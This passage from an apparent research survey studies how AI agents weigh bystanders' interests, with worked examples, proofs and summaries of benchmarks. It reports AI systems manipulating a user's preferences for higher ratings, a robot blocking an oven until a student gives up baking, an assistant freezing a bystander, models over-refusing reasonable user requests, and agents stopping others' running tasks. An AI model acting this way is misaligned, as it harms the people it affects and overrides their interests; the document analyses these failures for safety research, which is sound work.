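The agent's remaining option is to ask before acting. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, assume that an agent should change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. In their example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch, and there are boxes, doors and a carpet in the way. The robot treats anything it hasn't been told about as off limits, plans the best route under that restriction, and looks for a question whose answer might allow a better route.

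The robot chooses its question by minimax regret. The regret of a question is how much worse off the robot ends up than if it had asked the best question, and the robot picks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose it can ask about only one thing, and that crossing the carpet would save six steps and moving a box would save four. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and moving the box would have been fine, so it loses four steps. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is forbidden and crossing the carpet would have been fine, so it loses six. It therefore asks about the carpet. The robot doesn't need to know how likely either answer is, so it can use this method without knowing anything about people's preferences. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a short version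 of the work, reports that the method was faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best existing heuristic.

That work assumed the robot already had at least one safe route. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), every route to the switch might disturb something that matters. The robot asks questions, such as whether it may move a certain box, and tries to find a safe route or prove that there isn't one with as few questions as possible on average.

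The robot asks the user all these questions. If the carpet belongs to a flatmate, the user's permission shows only that the user doesn't mind. The robot could ask the flatmate as well, but in an office of thirty people, asking everyone becomes a burden, and some of them may have reasons to misreport what they want.

The problem is even harder if the robot can't reach the bystander. The next student may not arrive until tomorrow, and nobody may know yet who it will be. If the robot treats silence as refusal, one absent person can rule out every useful route. It could instead guess from behaviour or the state of the kitchen, and accept that some guesses will be wrong.

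The robot can also ask only about features in its description of the world. If that description omits traces of peanut, the robot will never ask about them, even when the allergic student is present. If the description includes them, the robot may not need to ask, because disinfecting the counter takes only one more step than wiping it, which is probably less trouble than finding out who is coming to cook.

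## How badly does each method fail when its model of bystanders is wrong?

In most of the kitchen experiments, the robot knew which student was coming next. A real robot would have to guess, and would sometimes guess wrong. Running one small example through every method makes the failures easy to compare. Its numbers are made up, so the example shows how the methods can fail, but not how often they would.

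### The shared tool

A tall robot has finished with a tool it took from a low hook. It can keep the tool (A), leave it on a high shelf (B) or return it to the hook (C). The robot loses nothing with A, one point with B and two with C. The next person may be tall or short, or may not want the tool and prefer the hook free for a coat. The table shows how likely each type of person is and what each option is worth to them.

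| Next person | Probability | A: keep | B: high shelf | C: low hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Short | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Doesn't want the tool | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

If both caring coefficients are 1, the robot's score for each option is the next person's expected value minus the robot's cost:

A: 0.2 × 10 − 0 = 2

B: 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 6

C: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 − 2 = 6.4

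The robot should therefore return the tool to the hook. The margin is narrow because using the shelf is less work for the robot and better for everyone except the short person.

### Wrong people, wrong probabilities and wrong scales

The next table shows the scores the robot would calculate with various mistakes in its model. In the last three rows, the robot uses the worst case over its list of people instead of the expected value.

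| Robot's model | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | 6.4 | C |
| Everyone is tall and wants the tool, like the robot | 0 | 9 | 7 | B |
| The short type's probability goes to the tall type | 2 | 9 | 6.4 | B |
| The third type's values are ten times too large | 20 | 24 | 17.2 | B |
| Worst case, correct list | 0 | −1 | 4 | C |
| Worst case, short type missing | 0 | 9 | 4 | B |
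| Worst case, with an extra type worth 5, 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | A |

A robot that treats everyone as a copy of itself makes the same mistake as the robot in Alamdari and colleagues' experiment that put the salt on the top shelf.

The robot in the third row knows that some people don't want the tool, but believes that nobody is short. A much smaller error would have led to the same wrong choice, because B overtakes C as soon as the robot moves more than 0.04 of the probability from the short type to the tall type. For example, a robot that thinks 25% of people are short also leaves the tool on the shelf.

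When the robot's model has the third type's values ten times too large, it still has everyone's preferences and probabilities right. The robot goes wrong only because that type's values are on a different scale from the others', a mistake that watching people would not reveal.

The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so it protects the short person even if the robot thinks such a person is very unlikely. But it can't protect someone who isn't on the list. A designer could add every type of person they can think of, but this can also go wrong. Suppose they add someone who benefits only if the robot keeps the tool. Every option now leaves somebody with nothing, so the worst case is 0 for all three and the robot picks the one that takes the least effort. The designer could delete the least likely types, but would then have to decide how unlikely a person must be before the robot may ignore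 them.

### Methods without a list of people

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't need to know who is coming. Suppose that its only auxiliary reward measures how well the robot itself could use the tool if it came back later with empty hands. The robot is tall, so the three options are worth 0, 10 and 9 to it. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the tool was on the hook, the changes in value are 9, 1 and 0. With a weight of λ on the penalty, the scores are:

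A: −9λ

B: −1 − λ

C: −2

The robot keeps the tool if λ is below 1/8, leaves it on the shelf if λ is between 1/8 and 1, and returns it to the hook if λ is above 1. It never considers whether anyone is short. A high λ gives the right answer only because the tool started on the hook. If the tool had started on the shelf, the robot would have put it back there.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests that a designer can lower the weight until the agent behaves effectively. That would work here if the designer started with a weight well above 1, because the robot has already finished its own job and the designer would have no reason to lower the weight.

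The result also depends on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline that Turner and colleagues prefer, doing nothing means keeping the tool, because it is already in the robot's hand. The changes in value are then 0, 10 and 9, and the robot keeps the tool whatever the weight. If the designer returns to the starting-state baseline but penalises only losses, the tall robot is no longer penalised for using the shelf. It chooses the shelf for any λ above 1/9 and never returns the tool to the hook.

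The calculation is generous to AUP because it ignores the robot's ability to use a tool it keeps, which AUP is supposed to measure. If the robot counts the tool in its hand as worth 10, the change for option A is only 1, and the robot keeps the tool until λ reaches 2.

A robot that counts people's options can make a similar mistake. Suppose it scores 10 points if the next person can get the tool, whether or not they want it. If it thinks everyone can reach the shelf, B scores 9 and C scores 8, so it chooses B. If it knows who can reach what, it chooses C. For example, if the person who doesn't want the tool is tall, B scores 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and C still scores 8. The robot makes the right choice here without knowing what anybody wants, but it would also put the tool on the hook if everyone wanted the hook for a coat.

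### How much can a wrong estimate cost in total?

Let W(a) be the true expected value of action a to other people, c(a) its cost to the robot, and α the caring coefficient for other people. The true score of an action is

J(a) = αW(a) − c(a)

The robot doesn't know W, so it uses an estimate that is wrong by at most ε for every action. Its estimated score, Ĵ(a), is then wrong by at most αε. Call the action with the highest true score a* and the action that the robot chooses â. Then

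J(â) ≥ Ĵ(â) − αε ≥ Ĵ(a*) − αε ≥ J(a*) − 2αε

The middle step holds because the robot chose the action with the highest estimated score. The regret, or the gap between the best possible true score and the robot's true score, is therefore at most 2αε.

In the shared-tool example, the robot moved 0.3 of the probability to the wrong type, and values range from 0 to 10. Its estimate for any action can therefore be wrong by at most 0.3 × 10 = 3, so with α = 1 the regret can be as high as 6. The actual regret is 6.4 − 6 = 0.4.

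The regret is so much smaller partly because A and C are each worth the same to tall and short people, so the robot misjudges only B. It overestimates B by 3 points, which limits the regret to 3. The robot also thinks B is 2.6 points better than C, so B is really 0.4 points worse.

The bound grows with α, because a robot that gives other people more weight relies more on its estimate of what they want. With α = 10, the same robot still chooses the shelf, because raising α doesn't correct its assumption that everyone is tall, and its regret rises to 13.

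The bound is also hard to use in practice, because it requires knowing ε, or how wrong the robot could be about people whose goals nobody has observed.

### A small regret and a large loss

A short person who arrives can't reach the tool and loses 9 points, which is everything the tool was worth to them. A designer who checked only the total score could miss this harm, because the robot still achieves 6 out of a possible 6.4, or about 94%, a regret of only 0.4.

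The two figures fit together as follows:

| Effect of choosing B instead of C | Change in the expected total |
|---|---|
| Short person loses 9, with probability 0.3 | −2.7 |
| Tall person gains 1, with probability 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Person who doesn't want the tool gains 4, with probability 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Robot saves effort | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.4 |

The robot multiplies the short person's loss by the probability that a short person comes in, then offsets it with other people's gains. Both steps shrink the loss in the robot's calculation, but a short person who comes in still bears all of it. If a hundred people come in one after another, about thirty will be unable to reach the tool, and all of them will be short.

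Members of rarer groups can lose even more. A group that makes up 1% of visitors could lose 40 points each and add only 0.4 to the regret, even if nobody else gained anything.

A person can also lose a lot when the robot's model is correct. If 25% of people really were short and 55% were tall, B would score 6.5 and C would score 6.4. A robot with a perfect model would choose the shelf with zero regret, and a short person would still lose 9 points. The bound limits only how far the robot falls short of the best total, so it doesn't rule out large individual losses when the robot achieves that total.

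A similar bound applies to the worst-case rule. If the robot's estimate of every person's value is within ε of the truth, its estimate of the lowest value is too. The score based on the worst-off person is then at most 2ε below the best possible score. This bound is more informative about individuals, but only if the list includes everyone.

### What have researchers tested?

Researchers have published few experiments in which they deliberately give an agent a wrong model of people. Most of these experiments concern a person the agent serves or learns from, not a bystander. None seems to give a robot a wrong list of several bystanders and then measure what each one loses.

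Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report the most optimistic results, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they find that in the worst case a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to a very wrong estimate of what they want. When actions vary continuously, Hong et al. can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that the robot happens to observe, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

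They also prove a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's predictions in the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, but argue that the condition holds for many natural biases.

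In gridworld experiments, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint, and the robot had to infer how much the goal was worth. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to the future. Small differences between these people and the robot's model of them led to small errors in the inferred reward.

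They found the same with data from ten real people who played Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then gradually changed the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. But in all these experiments the robot had to infer only one unknown number, while a bystander's goals could differ in many ways.

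The guarantees can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a formula for how much divergence a wrong discount factor can cause. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 9. The divergence between a person who always does the same thing and a model that expects them to choose at random among five actions is only 1.6. When the formula is this loose, the experiments are better evidence.

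Skalse and Abate, who proved the more pessimistic theorems about inferred rewards, object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object to measuring errors by the ordinary distance between two rewards, because two rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

The type of mistake people make seems to matter less than whether the robot knows about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used randomly generated decision problems and a driving environment to compare robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more damage than the differences between types. In one example, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two rewards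 and goes to it. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the other one.

### Mistakes about what people could have done

The shared-tool robot is wrong about what a short person can do. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper one with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they prefer paying more for fewer peanuts.

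In one study, a robot watched a simulated person in four gridworlds and tried to learn how bad it was to cross lava. The researchers tested five kinds of error in the robot's assumptions about which routes the person could have taken. Median regret was zero for every kind, so the robot usually behaved as well as it would have with the right information. But one kind led to a few very large losses. In these cases, the robot wrongly thought the person could take the best route, and it also didn't know about some of the person's other options. At worst, the robot took the person's choice as the worst one available and inferred the opposite of what they wanted.

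Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. This happens if the person would make the same choice from their real options as from those the robot assumes they have, and if the robot is as likely to make any given mistake as its reverse. The tall robot's case meets neither condition, because a short person would behave differently if they could reach the shelf, and the robot always overestimates what short people can reach.

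### Tests of AUP and empowerment

The gridworld tests of AUP are good evidence that its auxiliary rewards don't have to match anyone's goal. Turner and colleagues drew these rewards at random, and as few as five were enough for AUP to work. Two of their five gridworlds included a human, who was either walking back and forth in the agent's way or waiting for a pallet. These humans had no tasks of their own to attempt after the agent acted, so the tests don't show what happens when people's abilities differ from the agent's.

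When Du and colleagues left the true goal off the goal-inferring robot's list, the comparison with their empowerment robot was uneven, because the empowerment robot still had correct information about how the person could move. They did test their variance-based substitute for empowerment in the same gridworld. The success rate stayed at 99% or higher, although people took 40% to 70% more steps to reach their goals than with true empowerment. In the rare failures, the robot blocked the goal, as the goal-inferring robot had done.

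Yang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test with bystanders. They compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal, on 100 generated layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when maximising empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
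| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the last row differs so much because of how each assistant models the bystander. The goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it, while the empowerment assistant's random simulations already allow for some interference. This explanation is plausible, but the two assistants also had different objectives, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from the model of the bystander.

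### Would the robot notice its mistake?

A mistake is obvious when a person does something the robot's model rules out. Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then stop relying on the model and switch to a safe default. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a less drastic check, in which the robot estimates how well each of its hypotheses explains the person's behaviour. If none fits, its confidence should be low and it should not favour any of them. The researchers tried this on demonstrations that people gave to a robot arm with seven joints.

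Neither check would help the robot with the shared tool. Suppose it believes that 80% of people are tall and the other 20% don't want the tool, so it leaves the tool on the shelf. It expects one person in five to leave without the tool, but half do, because short people can't reach it. Nobody has done anything impossible, and the hypothesis that these people didn't want the tool fits every case perfectly.

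If the robot updates its probabilities accordingly, it concludes that half of all people are tall and half don't want the tool. Its scores for A, B and C become 5, 9 and 5.5. The shelf led the hook by 2.6 points before the robot saw anyone, and now leads by 3.5. The robot has grown more confident in its mistake with more data because it counted the people it harmed as people who didn't mind.

The robot could discover the mistake by sometimes leaving the tool on the hook. It would then find that 80% of people take the tool from the hook but only 50% from the shelf. A lack of interest can't explain that difference if the same mix of people comes in each time. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate choice from observed behaviour, so their method could in principle learn about people's reach this way. But if no short people come in while the robot is learning, it will find no difference.

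Even bad errors may go unnoticed. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions don't hold could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

| Method | What it must get right | How it can fail | Could the agent notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving its own options | The baseline and the weight, and that other people have similar abilities | Keeps the tool or leaves it on the shelf | No, because other people's losses don't enter its calculation |
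| Expected value for others | Each person's values and probability | Chooses the shelf if it underestimates how many people are short | Sometimes, if people take the tool less often than it expects |
| Worst case | A complete list without implausible people | Chooses the shelf if the short person is missing, and keeps the tool if one odd person is added | It can check whether every option has the same worst case, but a missing person is harder to detect |
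| Adding utilities | A common scale | Chooses the shelf if one person's values are ten times too large | No, because the inflated values describe the same preferences |
| Counting options | What each person is able to do | Chooses the shelf if it thinks everyone can reach it | Yes, if it sees short people with the tool in both places |
| Inferring preferences | How people choose and what they could have chosen | Mistakes being unable to reach the tool for not wanting it | Only if no hypothesis fits, or if it varies where it leaves the tool |

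## What if bystanders react to the agent?

In the shared-tool example, people kept coming in and reaching for the tool in the same way, however the robot behaved. Real people may react to a robot they meet every day. If they know that it weighs their losses, they may overstate them, or exaggerate their reactions if it learns by watching. People it keeps obstructing may also stop wanting what they can't have.

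### What the fixed-policy assumption buys

By giving other people fixed policies, Alamdari and colleagues treat them as part of the environment, which leaves the robot with an ordinary single-agent problem. Let π_B(b | s) be the probability that a student does b in state s. From the robot's side, the probability of moving to s′ after its own action a is

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

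where the sum runs over everything the student might do, and P gives the result of both actions together. As long as π_B stays the same, so does T, and the robot can learn by trial and error, much as it would learn to work around a dishwasher on a timer. The student's value function also stays the same if their reward does, so the robot knows what it is trying to protect.

A fixed policy can include reactions to the state of the kitchen, such as "if the oven is busy, make tea", but not a student changing that rule after working out how the robot behaves. Suppose the robot spends one step each evening putting away a stray bowl, which saves the next student three steps. Students notice and leave all ten of their bowls out. The robot now counts thirty steps saved a night, although the students would have put away nine of the bowls if the robot had never started.

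When the robot changes its policy, the bystander's policy π_B may change too, which would make the robot's estimates of T and V out of date. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' Disempower-Grid never reacts this way.

### Overstating a loss

Suppose a robot has finished with the only mixing bowl and can leave it at Ana's bench or at Ben's. The bowl is worth 6 points to Ana and 4 to Ben. The robot asks both of them how much they value each option, then picks the option with the higher reported total. If both are honest, Ana gets the bowl. If Ben claims 7, he gets it, and the true total falls from 6 to 4. Ana can then claim 8, and either of them can keep going higher. This is the kind of scale error described in the previous section, except that people now have a reason to cause it.

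The designer could cap reports at 10. Ana and Ben would then both say 10, so the robot would learn which bench each prefers but not how much they care. With more people, this becomes a majority vote. Nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options, but a large loss to one person counts no more than a small loss to another.

When there are three options, for example because the robot can also leave the bowl halfway, a bystander can gain by lying even if everyone's reports must add up to the same total.

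| | Ana's bench | Halfway | Ben's bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben's values | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ben's false report | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If everyone reports honestly, the bowl goes halfway, for a total of 0.8. If Ben lies, the reported totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 1, so the bowl goes to his bench. He gains 0.2 and Ana loses 0.4.

### Paying for the difference your report makes

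The pivot mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed, removes the reason to lie. Everyone reports their values, and the robot picks the option with the highest reported total. Each person i then pays

(the best total the others could have had without i) − (the others' total under the chosen option)

If Ana and Ben are honest, Ana gets the bowl and pays 4, because Ben would have had it without her. She is still 2 points ahead. If Ben claims 7, he gets the bowl but pays 6 for something worth 4 to him, so he does better by telling the truth.

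The following proof works for any number of people. Person i's report can't affect the first term of the payment. Apart from that term, i ends up with their own true value plus the others' reported total. The robot maximises i's reported value plus that same total. If i reports truthfully, the robot therefore maximises exactly what i wants it to, whatever the others report. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes mechanisms of this type as making people bear the externalities of their own strategic behaviour.

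The mechanism needs reports, so it can't include a student who hasn't arrived yet. Even someone who is present and honest may not have a settled number to report. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often work out their preferences while answering, so how the robot asks can change the answer.

It also needs payments. The proof assumes that people value money in the same units as bowls, and a poor student may offer less than a rich one to avoid the same hardship. The payments can look unfair. Suppose the user would gain 5 points from blocking a doorway and a bystander would lose 6. The robot leaves the doorway clear, but the bystander has to pay 5, because the user would have gained those 5 points if the bystander hadn't taken part.

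A designer can drop the first term from the bystander's payment without affecting honesty. The bystander then pays nothing for a clear doorway and receives 5 if the robot blocks it. But someone has to fund that payment, and if the amount charged to the user depends on the user's own report, the user could have a reason to lie.

Finally, the robot needs to know who is taking part. If Cara would gain 3 points from having the bowl at Ben's bench and nobody asks her, Ana gets it, although Ben and Cara together would gain 7 if Ben got it. Invented participants are also a problem. If Ben reports 10 and makes up a friend who also reports 10, Ben gets the bowl, and nobody pays anything because neither report changes the outcome by itself. The proof still holds for each participant, but it doesn't cover one person who controls two reports.

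### Misleading a robot that learns by watching

A robot could learn from what people do instead of asking them for numbers, but people can exaggerate with actions too. An assistance game models a robot helping a person whose reward function it doesn't know. With one person, both want the robot to learn the right reward. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a later paper from the same project, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot with several principals, the people it acts for. Each principal has a private reward function Rᵢ and shows the robot one trajectory τᵢ, a sequence of states and actions. The robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, but each principal wants it to maximise their own.

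A method for turning demonstrations into robot behaviour is "straightforward" if every person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply two theorems that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and 1978. If people care only about what the robot does afterwards, and may have any preferences, a straightforward method that doesn't use chance must either limit the robot to two outcomes or let one person decide. A straightforward method that uses chance must be a random mixture of two-outcome rules and rules under which one person chooses from a set of lotteries.

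The condition that people "may have any preferences at all" is important. Suppose everyone has a favourite spot along a corridor for the bowl and likes other spots less the further they are from it. The robot can ask an odd number of people for their favourites and put the bowl at the middle one, and nobody gains by lying. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences about real tasks usually follow such a simple pattern.

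They also show how to mislead a common learning method, which makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ana's demonstration leaves 20% of a shelf for tea and Ben wants 60%. An honest demonstration from Ben would bring the average to 40%. If he fills the whole shelf with tea instead, the average is 60%, which is exactly what he wanted. In general, the features that person i should aim to show are

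N × (what i wants the robot to do) − (the sum of what the others showed)

where N is the number of people. Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the closest possible demonstration in polynomial time, which means roughly that the calculation stays manageable as the problem grows. In the earlier paper's simulations, on a five-by-six gridworld, one simulated person did best by being honest when the other had similar preferences. When the other's preferences were very different, the algorithm found a misleading demonstration that worked better.

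### Making the demonstration matter

Their remedy is to learn from actions that have real consequences for the person demonstrating. They call such a mechanism "collegial". Person i now maximises

β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + expected Rᵢ(what the robot does)

where β is the weight on the demonstration's own consequences. If Ben has to live with a shelf full of tea for a month, he has less reason to fill it for show.

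Suppose rewards are whole numbers no larger than M. Fickinger and colleagues state, without printing a proof, that every mechanism is straightforward if β is greater than M. If the robot acts only once, this follows because a false demonstration loses the person at least β and can't gain them more than M. They could still choose tactically between two equally good demonstrations, but would never gain by showing something they like less. If the robot acts for k steps, it could affect the person's reward by as much as k × M, so this argument needs β to exceed k × M.

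A smaller β also makes lying worthwhile more often. Suppose three students each use one of three appliances, and the robot then keeps clear of the one with the most users, breaking ties at random. The appliances are worth u₁, u₂ and u₃ to one student, from best to worst, and these values add up to 1. If the other two students use the second and third appliances, this student can honestly use the first, which creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average, or lie by using the second, which guarantees u₂. With β = 0, lying is better for the student whenever u₂ is above 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible preferences. With β = 1, the student also loses u₁ − u₂ by using an appliance they like less, so lying is better for only a ninth of possible preferences.

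In the later paper's gridworld simulation, a strategic person had reason to be honest once β was above about 100, and the total reward rose significantly. Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day it was posting racist remarks that pranksters had fed it. They make the plausible but untested argument that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have got the writers into trouble.

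Even an honest demonstration may not reveal enough. In the example with three places for the bowl, Ana would choose her own bench and Ben his, so neither demonstration would show that the halfway spot has the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people take turns in control and carrying out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so that each person gradually reveals a full ranking.

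### Principals and bystanders

These people are all principals, whom the robot exists to serve. A bystander usually cooks dinner to eat, not to teach the robot, so this ordinary behaviour already has the real consequences that the remedy requires. Bystanders may not even know that the robot is learning from them. They also have less reason to mislead a robot that gives them little weight.

But if the robot will use what it learns for a year, one unwanted dinner may be worth it to keep the oven free. β in the formula is then very low. The remedy also works only if people can act, so it doesn't help the student who has never been able to use the kitchen. A designer who replaces demonstrations with a questionnaire also loses the protection.

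Bystanders can't manipulate a robot that ignores what they say and do, as an AUP agent does, but such a robot also learns nothing about what they want.

### Lowering one's aims

What bystanders value can also change without their trying to influence the robot. Suppose an evening's baking is worth 10 points to a student and an evening with only tea is worth 4. A robot saves 3 points an evening by parking in front of the oven. It should move, because the student loses 6. But suppose it parks there for five evenings before anyone teaches it to consider bystanders, and by then the student values baking at only 5. The measured loss is now 1, so the robot stays, and the student still has only tea every evening.

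Here, the robot would find a loss of only 1 even if it knew exactly what the student wants, so this differs from mistaking a person who can't reach the tool for one who doesn't want it.

The philosopher Jon Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour grapes* (2010), an essay first printed in 1982. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks this only because he can't have the grapes, yet a utilitarian who goes by his wants would find no loss in keeping them from him. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's similar argument that a hungry and homeless person can score high on desire-fulfilment after learning to want little. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are "actually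 bad bases for social policy".

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) extends the worry to AI systems that learn from people's behaviour, which could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. These are philosophical arguments, and the evidence on how often people adapt is mixed. Robeyns describes a study by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But Robeyns also quotes David Clark, who found only "limited support for the adaptation argument" in development research.

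A robot could easily infer adaptation where there is none. Robeyns reports the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that observers may mistake a practical obstacle for a psychological one, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Students also sometimes give up baking because they have found something they like better, and a robot that treated this as adaptation would keep the oven free when nobody wanted it.

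### Which version of the person counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a mathematical model of this problem. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, to an ordinary Markov decision process. This includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

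T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The designer must then decide which version of the person should judge each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 at first and +100 once he believes them. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans for three steps or more, because the later ratings outweigh the first. They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, every optimal policy causes the change, provided the agent plans far enough ahead.

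The same thing can happen to the student at the oven. Over T evenings, with T at least 5, the robot's savings minus the student's losses come to

3T − (5 × 6) − (T − 5) × 1 = 2T − 25

This is positive from the thirteenth evening. A robot that plans two weeks ahead would therefore block the oven on purpose until the student stopped caring, even though it gives the student's losses the same weight as its own. Carroll and colleagues compare a number of objectives, and the table applies several of them to this example. It assumes that the student would have kept wanting to bake if the robot had never come.

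| Whose judgement counts | Does the robot block the oven? |
|---|---|
| The student's on each evening | Yes, if it plans for 13 evenings or more |
| The student's at the end | Yes, if it plans for 5 evenings or more |
| The student's before the robot came | No |
| The student's as it would have developed without the robot | No |
| Every version of the student, each of which must do at least as well as if the robot did nothing | No |

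The approaches in the last three rows each have problems in other cases, even though they seem to work in this one. A robot that follows a person's original wishes may ignore a genuine change of mind, and it can push people into lives they come to hate. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one.

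Judging harm by how the person would have developed without the robot doesn't work if they had already adapted to something else. A short student may have stopped wanting the things on the top shelf years before the robot arrived, so the robot would detect no loss from leaving everything there.

The most cautious rule requires that no version of the person does worse than if the robot did nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is often the only policy that satisfies it. They proposed the rule for one person, and it would be even harder to satisfy for everyone who shares a kitchen.

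Carroll and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from the numbers whether a change is legitimate. If we keep Bob's ratings but change the story so that the system is teaching him something worthwhile, the influence may seem welcome. Their examples are small and invented, and they leave tests with real human data to later work.

Measuring what people can do avoids part of the problem. The student still can't reach the oven, so a count of their options stays low even after they have stopped wanting to bake. Sen and Nussbaum favour judging people's situations by their capabilities for much the same reason. But Robeyns notes that people may not use an option because they wrongly believe it isn't open to them. If the robot finally moves, the count recovers at once, though the student may keep making tea because they no longer check whether the oven is free.

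## Do language-model agents take account of people they do not serve?

Most of the agents so far had a reward formula that showed how much weight they gave to the next student's loss. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request in ordinary words and decides what to do about it, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. When it acts, it has no reward formula to consult, no caring coefficient that a designer could raise and no list of possible value functions. Whether it avoids harming a bystander depends on its training, its instructions and something like judgement.

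A language-model agent has a clear advantage over the kitchen robots because its training text contains a great deal about what people usually want and the difficulties they have, such as peanut allergies or trouble reaching high shelves. A language model might therefore supply the probabilities over utilities that Alamdari and colleagues had to take as given, and the 2026 version of AUP already gets its ratings of harm from language models. But a model can have this knowledge and still fail to act on it when a bystander is in the way of its task. Developers publish general rules for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, but only tests can show how agents behave. Several research groups ran such tests in 2026.

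### The other side of a conversation

Suppose an agent is selling a used car for its user. The buyer is a counterparty, whose interests conflict with the user's but who can ask questions, haggle and walk away. The user's flatmate, who borrows the car to get to work and hasn't heard about the sale, is a bystander and can do none of this.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how 13 models deal with counterparties played by another model. They defined harm as failing the user, for example by revealing the lowest price the user would accept. Refusing the user's own reasonable requests also counted, and three models had harm rates above 50% mainly for that reason. An agent that made the buyer pay as much as possible could score perfectly. Some scenarios involve an absent person, such as a witness whose name the agent should keep private, but the overall scores provide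 little evidence of how agents treat bystanders.

### Breaking what is already running

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, came closer to the bystander problem. In each of their 268 cases, a program is already doing useful work when the agent receives a job that needs the same resource, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. If the running task uses C_A of the resource, the new job needs C_B and the total is C_R, the two conflict when

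C_A + C_B > C_R

Other resources, such as a file lock, allow only one holder at a time. The agent can stop the running task that holds the resource, but it has no information about who owns that task or whether it has permission to stop it. Xie and colleagues kept a case only if the new job worked when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the running task held it, and worked again once that task released it.

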